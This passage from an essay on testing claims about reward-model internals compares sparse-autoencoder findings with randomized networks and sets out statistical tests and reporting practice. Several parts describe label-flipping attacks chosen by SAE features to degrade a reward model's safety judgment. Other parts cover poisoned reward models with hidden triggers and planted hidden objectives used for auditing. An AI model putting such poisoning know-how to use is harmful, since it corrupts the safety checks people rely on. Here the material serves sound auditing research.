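Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia models and on the randomized versions described earlier. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations had entries, with 32 features active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text. They sampled 100 features per SAE and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write an explanation of each one and test it. In their main test, the Llama model received texts with some tokens marked and used the explanation to classify whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

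For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the version that gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence scored close to chance. An untrained network can therefore get a good explanation score, but only if its tokens have stable vectors. Training the SAEs for two of the smaller models on ten times as much text gave similar results.

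One feature from layer 20 of a fully random model shows how this happens. It was most active on the token "Stark", in texts about the town of Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. A feature that detects a single token is easy to recognize in new texts. The explanation for this feature was wrong, since it described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

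The measure that did separate the models was how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Let p_t be the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its most activating texts. The spread is the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Average entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random models, so the random models' features did not become more abstract in later layers. High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning, because the version with random token vectors had the highest entropy throughout, but its features had poor explanations. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations.

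Explanation scores have sometimes distinguished trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which the scores did this effectively for one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues' own scores for random models were also relatively low when the models were small. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because a rare word often corresponds to a concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the data. Reward models take text as input, so a random one should yield many features with good explanations. But honesty, like a knight fork, need not correspond to a rare word, so features for honesty may be a better test of learning than features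 for weapons or insults.

Heap and colleagues argue that an SAE that finds features in a random network could be faithfully describing what the network does, which is to pass on the structure of its input. Suppose the input is a sparse mixture of concepts, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the concepts' directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, the same sparse mixture with new directions. A feature in a reward model can therefore be real and well described without being evidence about preferences.

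The entropy measure needs adapting for some reward models. The SAEs in two of the studies discussed below read activations at the end of each sentence or of the whole text, where the token is usually a punctuation mark, so nearly every feature would have low entropy, however abstract it was. A researcher could instead predict each feature's strength from counts of the words in the text. If these counts predict it almost perfectly, the feature is probably no more abstract than those in a random network.

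### Autoencoders with random parts

Randomizing the network tests whether a feature depends on the network's training. Randomizing part of the SAE leaves the trained network's activations unchanged, so it tests whether the feature depends on the SAE's training.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested four SAE designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%.

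Most reward-model studies that train their own SAEs use TopK, so the worst of these figures don't apply to them directly. But TopK still missed more than half of the features in the more realistic setting. A rare feature, such as one for a hidden trigger, could be important to a reward model but absent from its SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with random parts on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One version had a frozen random decoder and another a frozen random encoder. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for one SAE design in layer 12 of Gemma. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature predicts a label such as a text's topic. The editing score measures whether changing features alters one fact about a subject without changing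 the others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline does well on both. Across all models and designs, with three seeds each, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance.

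The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, and this baseline can learn a good deal about the activations. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations above the mean for a random direction (calculated here, not reported in the paper). Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature, but a direction can be useful without being that close.

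The part of the SAE to freeze depends on the claim being tested. An explanation describes when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. SAEs with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still have a trained encoder, so their good explanation scores are not very surprising. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. For a claim about w_r·d_i, the frozen decoder is the right comparison because its directions were never learned.

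Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The results don't show where a feature came from. A random direction in a trained network can respond to something meaningful because training has already given the network's activations meaningful structure.

Agreement between SAEs has a similar limit. In an early account of their work on language models, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues describe training two SAEs of different sizes on the same layer and focusing on the features that appeared in both. This removes features that arise by chance in a single SAE. But two SAEs trained on the same random transformer could agree just as well, since both would find its word vectors.

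### Predicting preferences

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use SAE features to build a small reward model. They take published SAEs for a chat model and find the 128 features that are active more often on chosen responses and the 128 that are active more often on rejected ones. They measure how far each response's activation extends along each of these 256 features' directions, and train a small network to turn the measurements into a score. The table gives the percentage of pairs ordered correctly with Gemma-2-9B as the backbone.

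| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Strengths of the selected SAE features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Full activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions achieve 93 to 97% of the selected directions' improvement over guessing (calculated from the table). The full activations are at least as accurate as the selected directions. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the chat model's activations, and the choice of SAE directions adds 1.4 to 2.9 points.

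Liu and colleagues argue that the SAE directions are more robust when the responses come from the chatbot being trained. When they used each reward model to filter training data, the resulting chatbots scored 79.9, 60.4 and 65.2 with SAE directions and 78.7, 59.5 and 64.9 with full activations. With about 1,000 test examples per dataset, differences this small could be due to chance. They could also arise because a reward model with 256 inputs has less room to overfit than one with several thousand. Filtering with the random-direction model would test this second explanation, but the main results don't include it.

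In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build an SAE into the reward model. Their model, SARM, keeps a Llama model's layers up to the middle one, adds the encoder of an SAE trained on that layer, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of feature strengths. Preference training updates the Llama layers and the weights in the sum but leaves the encoder fixed.

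SARM scored 73.6 on *RewardBench 2*. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The trained encoder helps, although nearly half of the gap comes from one of the six categories, questions with several correct answers, where the score fell from 79.6 to 64.9. But 68.4 is above the 66.5 listed for ArmoRM and the 64.9 for GPT-4o, so a reward model can reach a respectable accuracy without features trained to be interpretable.

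### Names and signs

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe SARM's features. They report that features for desirable content, such as calculations and ethical considerations, have positive weights in the reward, while features for offensive language and harmful advice have negative weights. They take this as evidence that the features influence SARM's reward in interpretable ways.

The signs of the feature weights would match the features' content in almost any trained reward model of this form. Under the gradient rule given earlier for the reward head, each preference pair raises a feature's weight if the feature is stronger in the chosen response and lowers it if the feature is stronger in the rejected one. A feature mostly active on rejected texts will therefore tend to get a negative weight, whether its encoder is trained or random.

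The descriptions are more informative, but some fit their sample texts loosely. The three samples for the "ethical considerations" feature include a closing line that offers further help, and those for "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about tourists in a bar. Zhang and colleagues already trained a random-encoder version, and running the same GPT-4o procedure on it would show how many of its features get equally convincing descriptions.

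The extended version of the other paper, *SparseRM* (2025), describes ten features selected for TruthfulQA and links four of them to judging correctness. The descriptions include "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Negation or disagreement". The paper concludes that the model has developed internal judgment mechanisms. But both descriptions would also fit features that respond to words such as "wrong" and "not", and a random network can have such features too. The backbone had not been trained as a reward model, so these features can't be evidence of what reward-model training adds.

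Unlike these two studies, *SAFER* trained its SAE on the activations of an actual reward model, built from Llama-3.2-1B or 3B. It adds up each feature's strength at the ends of sentences, separately for chosen responses (h⁺) and rejected ones (h⁻), and computes

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. GPT-4o then rated features for their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The 100 features with the largest |s| mostly scored close to 5, while 100 random features from the same SAE had a much wider spread. GPT-4o's ratings were the same as human ones for over 80% of a sample of 500 features.

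This is good evidence that the contrast score finds safety-related features. But the random features come from the same reward model, so the comparison can't show whether reward-model training produced the safety-related ones. The backbone was a chat model that could already refuse harmful requests, and the chosen response in safety data is often a refusal, so refusal features would probably rank near the top in the backbone too. *SAFER* also maps SAE features, finds that safety features cluster together, and reports the same pattern for three Qwen3 models. If these are ordinary language models, as their names suggest, the clusters don't depend on reward-model training.

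The names also don't reliably indicate what a feature does to the reward. The feature with the highest contrast score in *SAFER* scores 0.59, which by the formula means it is at least 3.9 times as strong in chosen responses as in rejected ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material. This may be because refusals often mention the harmful act they refuse. Conversely, the appendix lists one feature as unsafe although both GPT-4o and a human described it as being about avoiding harm.

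Length may also affect the contrast score. Because h⁺ and h⁻ are sums over sentences, a feature that is active in most sentences will get a positive score if the chosen responses have more sentences. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) had a related problem when it compared 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning. The high-reward pieces were longer, so a feature that separates the two groups may respond to length or to a finished solution. Dividing the sums by the number of sentences would remove the simplest form of this bias.

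### Changing a feature

Changing a feature and measuring the reward gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues picked the SARM feature most associated with safe responses on one benchmark and multiplied its weight by a constant. On a second benchmark, scores for safe responses to safety questions rose, while scores for all other responses barely changed.

The rise follows from how SARM computes its reward, because multiplying a positive weight w by c adds (c − 1)·w·f to the score of any response in which the feature has strength f. The feature was rarely active in other responses, even on new data, which is the useful finding. But a random encoder might also contain a feature this selective, since there are 16 times as many features as activation entries to choose from, so the same search should be run on the random-encoder model.

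In *SAFER*, the SAE is applied to a layer three quarters of the way up the model, so a feature's effect on the reward is not fixed in advance. Multiplying one feature by 5 raised the scores of chosen responses by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. The small effect on chat mainly shows that the feature is inactive there, which would also be true with a random reward head. The head contributes the sign of the effect, but for a single feature a random head would produce the right sign half the time. Repeating the test for all 32 safety features that *SAFER* selected would give much stronger evidence if nearly all of them moved the reward in the direction their contrast scores predict.

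*SAFER* also used its features to choose which preference labels to flip in order to damage a new reward model's judgment of safety. The table shows benchmark scores for the 1-billion-parameter model after flipping 5% of the labels.

| How the flipped pairs were chosen | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels flipped | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini's scores | 91.9 | 76.8 |
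| Largest reward difference | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| SAE trained on general text only | 73.8 | 88.0 |
| *SAFER* | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The SAE features did the most damage to safety and almost none to chat, so they are useful for this purpose and beat several simpler methods. A keyword search for refusals would be another natural baseline, since it would also mostly select safety pairs. The attack would work equally well if an SAE on the backbone chose the same pairs, so its success doesn't depend on where the features came from.

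The same is true of attempts to repair reward models. *SteerRM* (2026) creates pairs of responses that differ in format or style, finds the SAE features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them while the reward model scores new responses. The repair succeeds if it reduces the bias and leaves accuracy intact, even if the features already existed in the base model. It is still worth comparing SAE features with raw activations to find out whether the SAE is needed. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* makes this comparison and reports differences of only 0.2 to 2.1 points in four benchmark categories.

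An auditor can sometimes find and test a reward model's biases without an SAE. Suppose an SAE reveals a feature that is active on web addresses and lowers the reward. The auditor could test directly whether web addresses lower the reward by adding one to 50 responses and scoring them again. Someone who spent an hour reading the lowest-scoring responses might also have suspected this bias, so a fair comparison would count how many such biases people find in the same time with the SAE and by reading responses.

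### Useful features and learned features

The table separates claims that hold if the features are useful from claims that also need the features to be learned.

| Claim | Comparison made | Comparison still needed |
|---|---|---|
| SAE directions predict preferences (Liu and colleagues) | Random directions, full activations | None for accuracy |
| The model has judgment mechanisms (same work) | None for the descriptions | Random weights with trained embeddings |
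| SARM is accurate (Zhang and colleagues) | Random encoder | None for accuracy |
| SARM's rewards come from meaningful features (same work) | None for the descriptions | Descriptions of the random encoder's features |
| Features select influential safety pairs (*SAFER*) | Random pairs, reward differences, a language model | Keyword search |
| Features show how the reward model judges safety (same work) | Random features from the same SAE | Base model, label-shuffled model |

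### The missing experiment

The 1-billion-parameter reward model from *SAFER* would suit the full comparison because it is small and its training data are public. Its training took two passes over about 102,000 pairs, or roughly 800 updates, so training a second model on shuffled labels, reshuffled before the second pass, would take little compute.

A quick first step, which requires no new SAE, is to run the same preference pairs through the original chat model, encode its activations with the reward model's SAE, and recompute the contrast scores. Liu and colleagues similarly applied SAEs trained on the pretrained Gemma-2-2B to its chat version. Features with the same contrast score in both models existed before reward-model training. A lower score in the chat model is harder to interpret, because the SAE was fitted to the reward model. Repeating the test with an SAE trained on the chat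 model would show whether this explains the difference.

For the full version, the researcher trains SAEs with identical settings on five networks:

- the reward model
- the chat model it started from
- the label-shuffled model
- a network with trained embeddings and matched random weights elsewhere
- a reward model with a planted preference, such as one for responses that contain a particular harmless phrase, as a positive control

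With three seeds each, this makes 15 SAEs. Frozen-encoder and frozen-decoder versions for the reward model add six more. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train an SAE on 500 million tokens. If training time scales with the number of tokens, training all 21 on 100 million tokens each, the amount of general text *SAFER* used, would take about 50 hours on one GPU. It would probably take less for a model this small.

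The researcher then takes the 100 features with the largest contrast scores from each SAE, mixes them, and has a language model describe and rate each one without information about its source network. If the network with random weights gets as many top ratings for safety as the reward model, the ratings reflect the words in the responses. If the chat model matches the reward model but the random network doesn't, the ratings reflect what the chat model had already learned.

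Ratings don't measure a feature's effect on the reward, so the last step is to remove each of the 100 features in turn. The researcher records how each removal changes the score difference between the two responses, in units of that model's standard deviation. For the chat model, the researcher stores the final activations with and without each feature and applies 1,000 random heads to them. On average, half of the features will change a random head's score in the direction their contrast scores predict. If 90 of 100 do so in the reward model, and very few random heads reach that number, the trained head uses those features as signs of preference. If the features also have larger effects than those in the label-shuffled model, the human choices are the most likely reason.

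## Deciding whether a finding has survived

The same analysis will almost never give identical results on a reward model and on randomized models. The researcher needs a rule for how large a difference must be to count, preferably one chosen before seeing the results.

### The Monte Carlo test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a rule for any method whose result can be expressed as one number, T. For a probe, T could be accuracy on new pairs. For an attribution method, it could be the correlation between the attributions and the measured effects of changing each component. The researcher draws B random models, repeats the analysis on each, and computes

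p = (1 + number of random models with T at least as high as the reward model's) / (B + 1)

If the reward model were another draw from the same distribution, its T would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, so it would come first once in B + 1 times. The 1 in the numerator counts the reward model itself. With a threshold of 0.05, the rule gives false positives at most 5% of the time, whatever B is.

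The number of draws limits how small p can get. With 10 draws the minimum is 0.09, so no finding can pass. With 20 draws it is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. If even one of 20 random models does as well as the reward model, p is 2/21, or 0.095, and the finding fails.

A researcher who can train only five label-shuffled models instead of 20 can't get a p-value below 1/6 by counting ranks, but can use a t-test by assuming that the scores are normally distributed. Suppose the five models average 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the reward model scores 0.74. Another shuffled model's score would differ from that average with a standard deviation of 0.01 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.011, and the reward model's score is 7.3 times that far above the average. A one-sided t-test then gives a p-value of about 0.001, but five scores are too few to check whether they are normally distributed.

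The random models must go through every step of the analysis that the reward model went through. If the researcher tested 32 layers of the reward model and reported the best result, they must also test 32 layers of each random model and report that model's best result.

### Why more preference pairs are not enough

A large set of preference pairs makes the result for each model precise, but says little about how much models differ from one another. For one random model with accuracy a on n pairs, the variance of the measured accuracy is roughly

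variance = σ² + a(1 − a)/n

where σ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between random models. More pairs reduce only the second term. If σ is 0.03 and a is 0.66, the second term contributes a standard deviation of 0.005 with 10,000 pairs and 0.0005 with a million. The total stays at about 0.03 in both cases, so a single label-shuffled model could easily score 0.63 or 0.69. Only more models can show this spread.

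The number of trained models matters too. Nadaf reports 1,390 evaluations, but they come from only two reward models. The 695 pairs are the relevant sample for a claim about Skywork itself, but a claim about reward models in general has a sample size of two. To claim that a training recipe reliably produces some structure, a researcher should train several reward models with different random heads and data orders.

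### Many layers, many features

*The Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some where the signal seemed to predict the emotional situation.

Testing many parts of a reward model also raises the chance of a false positive. If a researcher tests 32 layers at a threshold of 0.05 and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0016 here. The Monte Carlo test then needs at least 639 draws to reach that threshold. It needs at least 1,299 for the 65 components of an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, and more than 327,000 for a sparse autoencoder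 with 16,384 features.

A researcher can avoid these numbers by recording only the highest result across all layers for each random model. A layer of the reward model passes if its result exceeds enough of these maxima, and 20 draws are again sufficient. If some layers give higher results in every model, they will determine the maxima, so the researcher should first standardize each layer's results across all the models, including the reward model.

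Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, applied such a correction to a reward model's behaviour. They had language models propose text features that a newer Skywork reward model might favour even though a stronger language model, acting as judge, disliked them. One candidate was three spaces between words. They multiplied each p-value by the number of candidates, then tested the 17 that remained on new prompts. Ten were significant for both the reward model and the judge. Testing on new prompts guards against candidates that did well on the first set by luck. A study of internals also needs random models, because a pattern that comes from the architecture will appear on new prompts too.

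### How demanding the comparison should be

Passing means little unless the reader knows what the finding had to beat. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, varied the difficulty deliberately. They studied circuits, small sets of connections that supposedly carry out a task without the rest of the network. Their three strict tests check whether

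- the circuit performs the task as well as the full model
- the network's performance without the circuit is unrelated to the full model's performance
- every connection in the circuit is needed

The positive controls were two small transformers that software had compiled from written programs, so each had a known circuit. Both circuits passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, another passed one, and the two from GPT-2 small passed none.

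A more flexible test compares each circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit passes if it reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 96 of them, which is enough under the binomial distribution to conclude that it would beat at least 90% of random circuits. The test gets harder as the random circuits get larger. The two GPT-2 circuits that had failed every strict test still beat random circuits 90% the size of the full model. They are clearly not arbitrary parts of the network, but they aren't complete and minimal explanations. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the circuit for comparing years without making it less faithful to the model.

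This test also requires more random models than the Monte Carlo test. A reward model that beats all 20 random models has a Monte Carlo p-value of 0.048, but we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would beat at least 86% of such models. To show with the same confidence that it would beat at least 90%, it must beat at least 29 random models without a loss.

In the first two strict tests, a circuit passes when the researcher finds no significant difference or dependence, so it passes more easily if the test is small or insensitive. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss a real departure. The same problem arises when a researcher reports that a reward model is "no different" from its base model because p is above 0.05. Supporting that claim requires an interval for the difference that excludes any difference large enough to matter.

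### A worked example

In an invented example, a linear probe on a reward model's activations picks the response people preferred in 74% of 8,000 new pairs. The researcher fits the same kind of probe to the base model, 20 label-shuffled models and 20 re-initialized models. None of the probes on the 40 randomized models reaches 74%.

| Compared with | Accuracy | Gain | What the researcher may claim |
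|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.24 | A probe can predict the choices from the activations |
| Re-initialized models | 0.58 | 0.16 | Training of some kind made the choices easier to predict |
| Label-shuffled models | 0.66 | 0.08 | The real labels affected what the activations contain |
| Base model | 0.71 | 0.03 | Preference training raised accuracy by 3 points |

The gain shrinks from 0.24 to 0.03 because the base model already supplies 88% of the probe's advantage over guessing.

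The label-shuffled models score below the base model, so training on arbitrary labels destroyed some of what pretraining had supplied. The gain of 0.08 over the label-shuffled models combines 0.05 that the real labels helped to preserve with 0.03 that they added. The 0.03 is the right figure to report for the claim that the model learned something from preferences. If the label-shuffled models had averaged 0.73 instead, arbitrary training would account for 0.02 of the 0.03 gain over the base model.

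The Monte Carlo test gives p = 0.048 against each set of 20 random models, but it doesn't apply to the base model because there is only one. The researcher instead compares the reward model's probe with the base model's probe on each pair. If the uncertainty is about the same as in Kirin's comparison of Ouro variants, the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 0.02 to 0.04 with 8,000 pairs. With 500 pairs it would be −0.01 to 0.07, so the researcher could not claim any gain over the base model. Training a few more reward models would show whether the 3-point gain is typical of the training recipe.

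Papers sometimes report gains over randomized models in standard deviations of the randomized models' scores. For the place-name probe in *The Dead Salmons*, Pythia's final layers exceeded the randomized models by about 25 standard deviations. Even a small raw gain can produce a large figure like this if the randomized models' scores vary little, so papers should report the raw gain next to it.

### When a finding passes and is still wrong

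*The Dead Salmons* argues that the deeper problem is non-identifiability, which means several incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well. More data and more random models don't solve it, because all these explanations may beat the random models.

One reason more than one explanation can survive is underspecification, where the data are too limited to separate them. It mainly affects probes, attributions and sparse autoencoders. If the polite responses in a dataset are also the longer ones, a direction for "politeness" and a direction for "length" may predict the reward equally well, and both could do much better in the reward model than in any randomized model. To separate the two, the researcher needs pairs in which the shorter response is the polite one.

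Behaviour can leave the same ambiguity. In the grid experiments by Michaud and colleagues, the learned reward was wrong when the grid had two goals, but agents trained on it earned almost as much true reward as agents trained on the correct function. Michaud and colleagues describe an environment where the error would matter, with an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn no true reward.

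*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves a related limit for reward-model benchmarks. Its four cases have identical reward functions and benchmark results and differ only in the reference model used for chatbot training, yet the effect of correcting a bias changes sign across them.

The other cause is overdetermination, the parallel pathways problem mentioned earlier for causal methods. *The Dead Salmons* illustrates it with a system that has an input X of 0 or 1, two components A and B that both copy X, and an output of 1 if either component is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the output still equals X, so A alone seems to explain the output. Switching off A gives the same evidence for B. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are equally small.

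A different intervention can distinguish these explanations. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1. An explanation that includes only B predicts 0, so this result rules it out. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that includes only A in the same way. Only the explanation with both components predicts every result.

In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that remain. For a reward model, that could mean writing that either of two groups of components is sufficient for the preference for safe answers, instead of naming only the group the search found first.

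### When a sound method fails the comparison

A method can also describe a network correctly and still fail to distinguish it from a random one, sometimes because the random network has the same property. For example, a saliency map may correctly highlight the only object in a picture for both networks. Similarly, a probe for length will do about as well on a re-initialized model as on a reward model that favours long answers. Adding irrelevant sentences to an answer and measuring the change in score would reveal that bias.

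In other cases the measure leaves little room for improvement. When a probe scores 99% on the base model, preference training can raise the score by at most one percentage point. Using harder pairs or training the probe on fewer examples leaves more room for a difference. Before concluding that a preference is absent, the researcher must show that the test would have detected it.

### Positive controls

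A positive control, a reward model with a planted preference, provides this evidence. Some suitable reward models already exist. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) trained reward models on preference pairs with an added bias, of controlled strength, towards a format or longer answers. At full strength, all its models reached more than 99% accuracy on the biased training data. The poisoned model in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* has a hidden trigger, and Michaud and colleagues' networks learned from a known true reward. Wang and colleagues injected biases to check how many their search could recover, but their method examines only inputs and outputs.

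The best-known planted objective is in a language model, not a reward model. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and had teams investigate it without knowing what the objective was. In a replication, Anthropic used 51 planted biases and kept 5 of them out of training as tests. Auditors of reward models could also work without knowing the planted objective, which prevents them from adjusting an analysis until it gives the answer they expect.

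A method that detects a planted preference may not detect a natural one. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to show one of three odd behaviours, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the behaviours with several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

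The oracles' accuracy averaged 41.1% on these models. It fell to 16.3% on "student" models of the same architectures that had learned the behaviours from the first models' responses. It was 10.8% when the researchers had built the behaviour into the original preference-training data instead of adding it afterwards. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that later training is easier to detect partly because its texts are stylistically unnatural.

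The kind of preference matters too. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent recovered planted racial biases more often than gender biases, and age biases least often.

A good positive control for a reward model should have its planted preference mixed into ordinary preference pairs from the start of training. Planting several preferences at different strengths is better than planting one. If the analysis detects a preference that shifts scores by one standard deviation but misses one that shifts them by 0.3, a negative result on the real reward model rules out only strong preferences of that kind.

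### Does usefulness matter more?

Some researchers would judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task, such as finding a bias or repairing a model, and would consider randomized models a distraction. *The Dead Salmons* shares the practical aim but argues that a test of usefulness can also mislead if it lacks a null or an estimate of uncertainty. For example, Liu and colleagues built accurate reward models on sparse autoencoder directions, but random directions did nearly as well.

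The reply is convincing, but as with sparse autoencoder features, a claim of usefulness needs a comparison with simpler tools. Only a claim about where a preference came from needs a randomized reward model. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses rather than test them.

### A reporting checklist

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, recommend defining the scope first, setting baselines, varying random seeds and reporting failures along with successes. *The Dead Salmons* adds explicit null models and the explanations that remain possible. For a claim about a reward model's internals, these recommendations come to the following:

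1. State the claim in one sentence, and name the exact reward model and the checkpoint it started from.
2. Describe the measure and the threshold for passing, and say whether you chose them before seeing the results.
3. Say how you built each comparison model, how many you drew, and whether their activations and scores match the reward model's in scale.
4. Give the number of preference pairs and the number of models separately.
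5. Report the raw result for every model, the gain over each kind of comparison model with an interval, and the p-value.
6. Count all the layers, components, features and settings you tried, and say how you corrected for them.
7. Describe the positive control, including how you planted the preference and the weakest version that the analysis detected.
8. List the other explanations that fit the results, and the pairs or interventions that could separate them.
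9. Report the comparisons that failed and those you didn't run.
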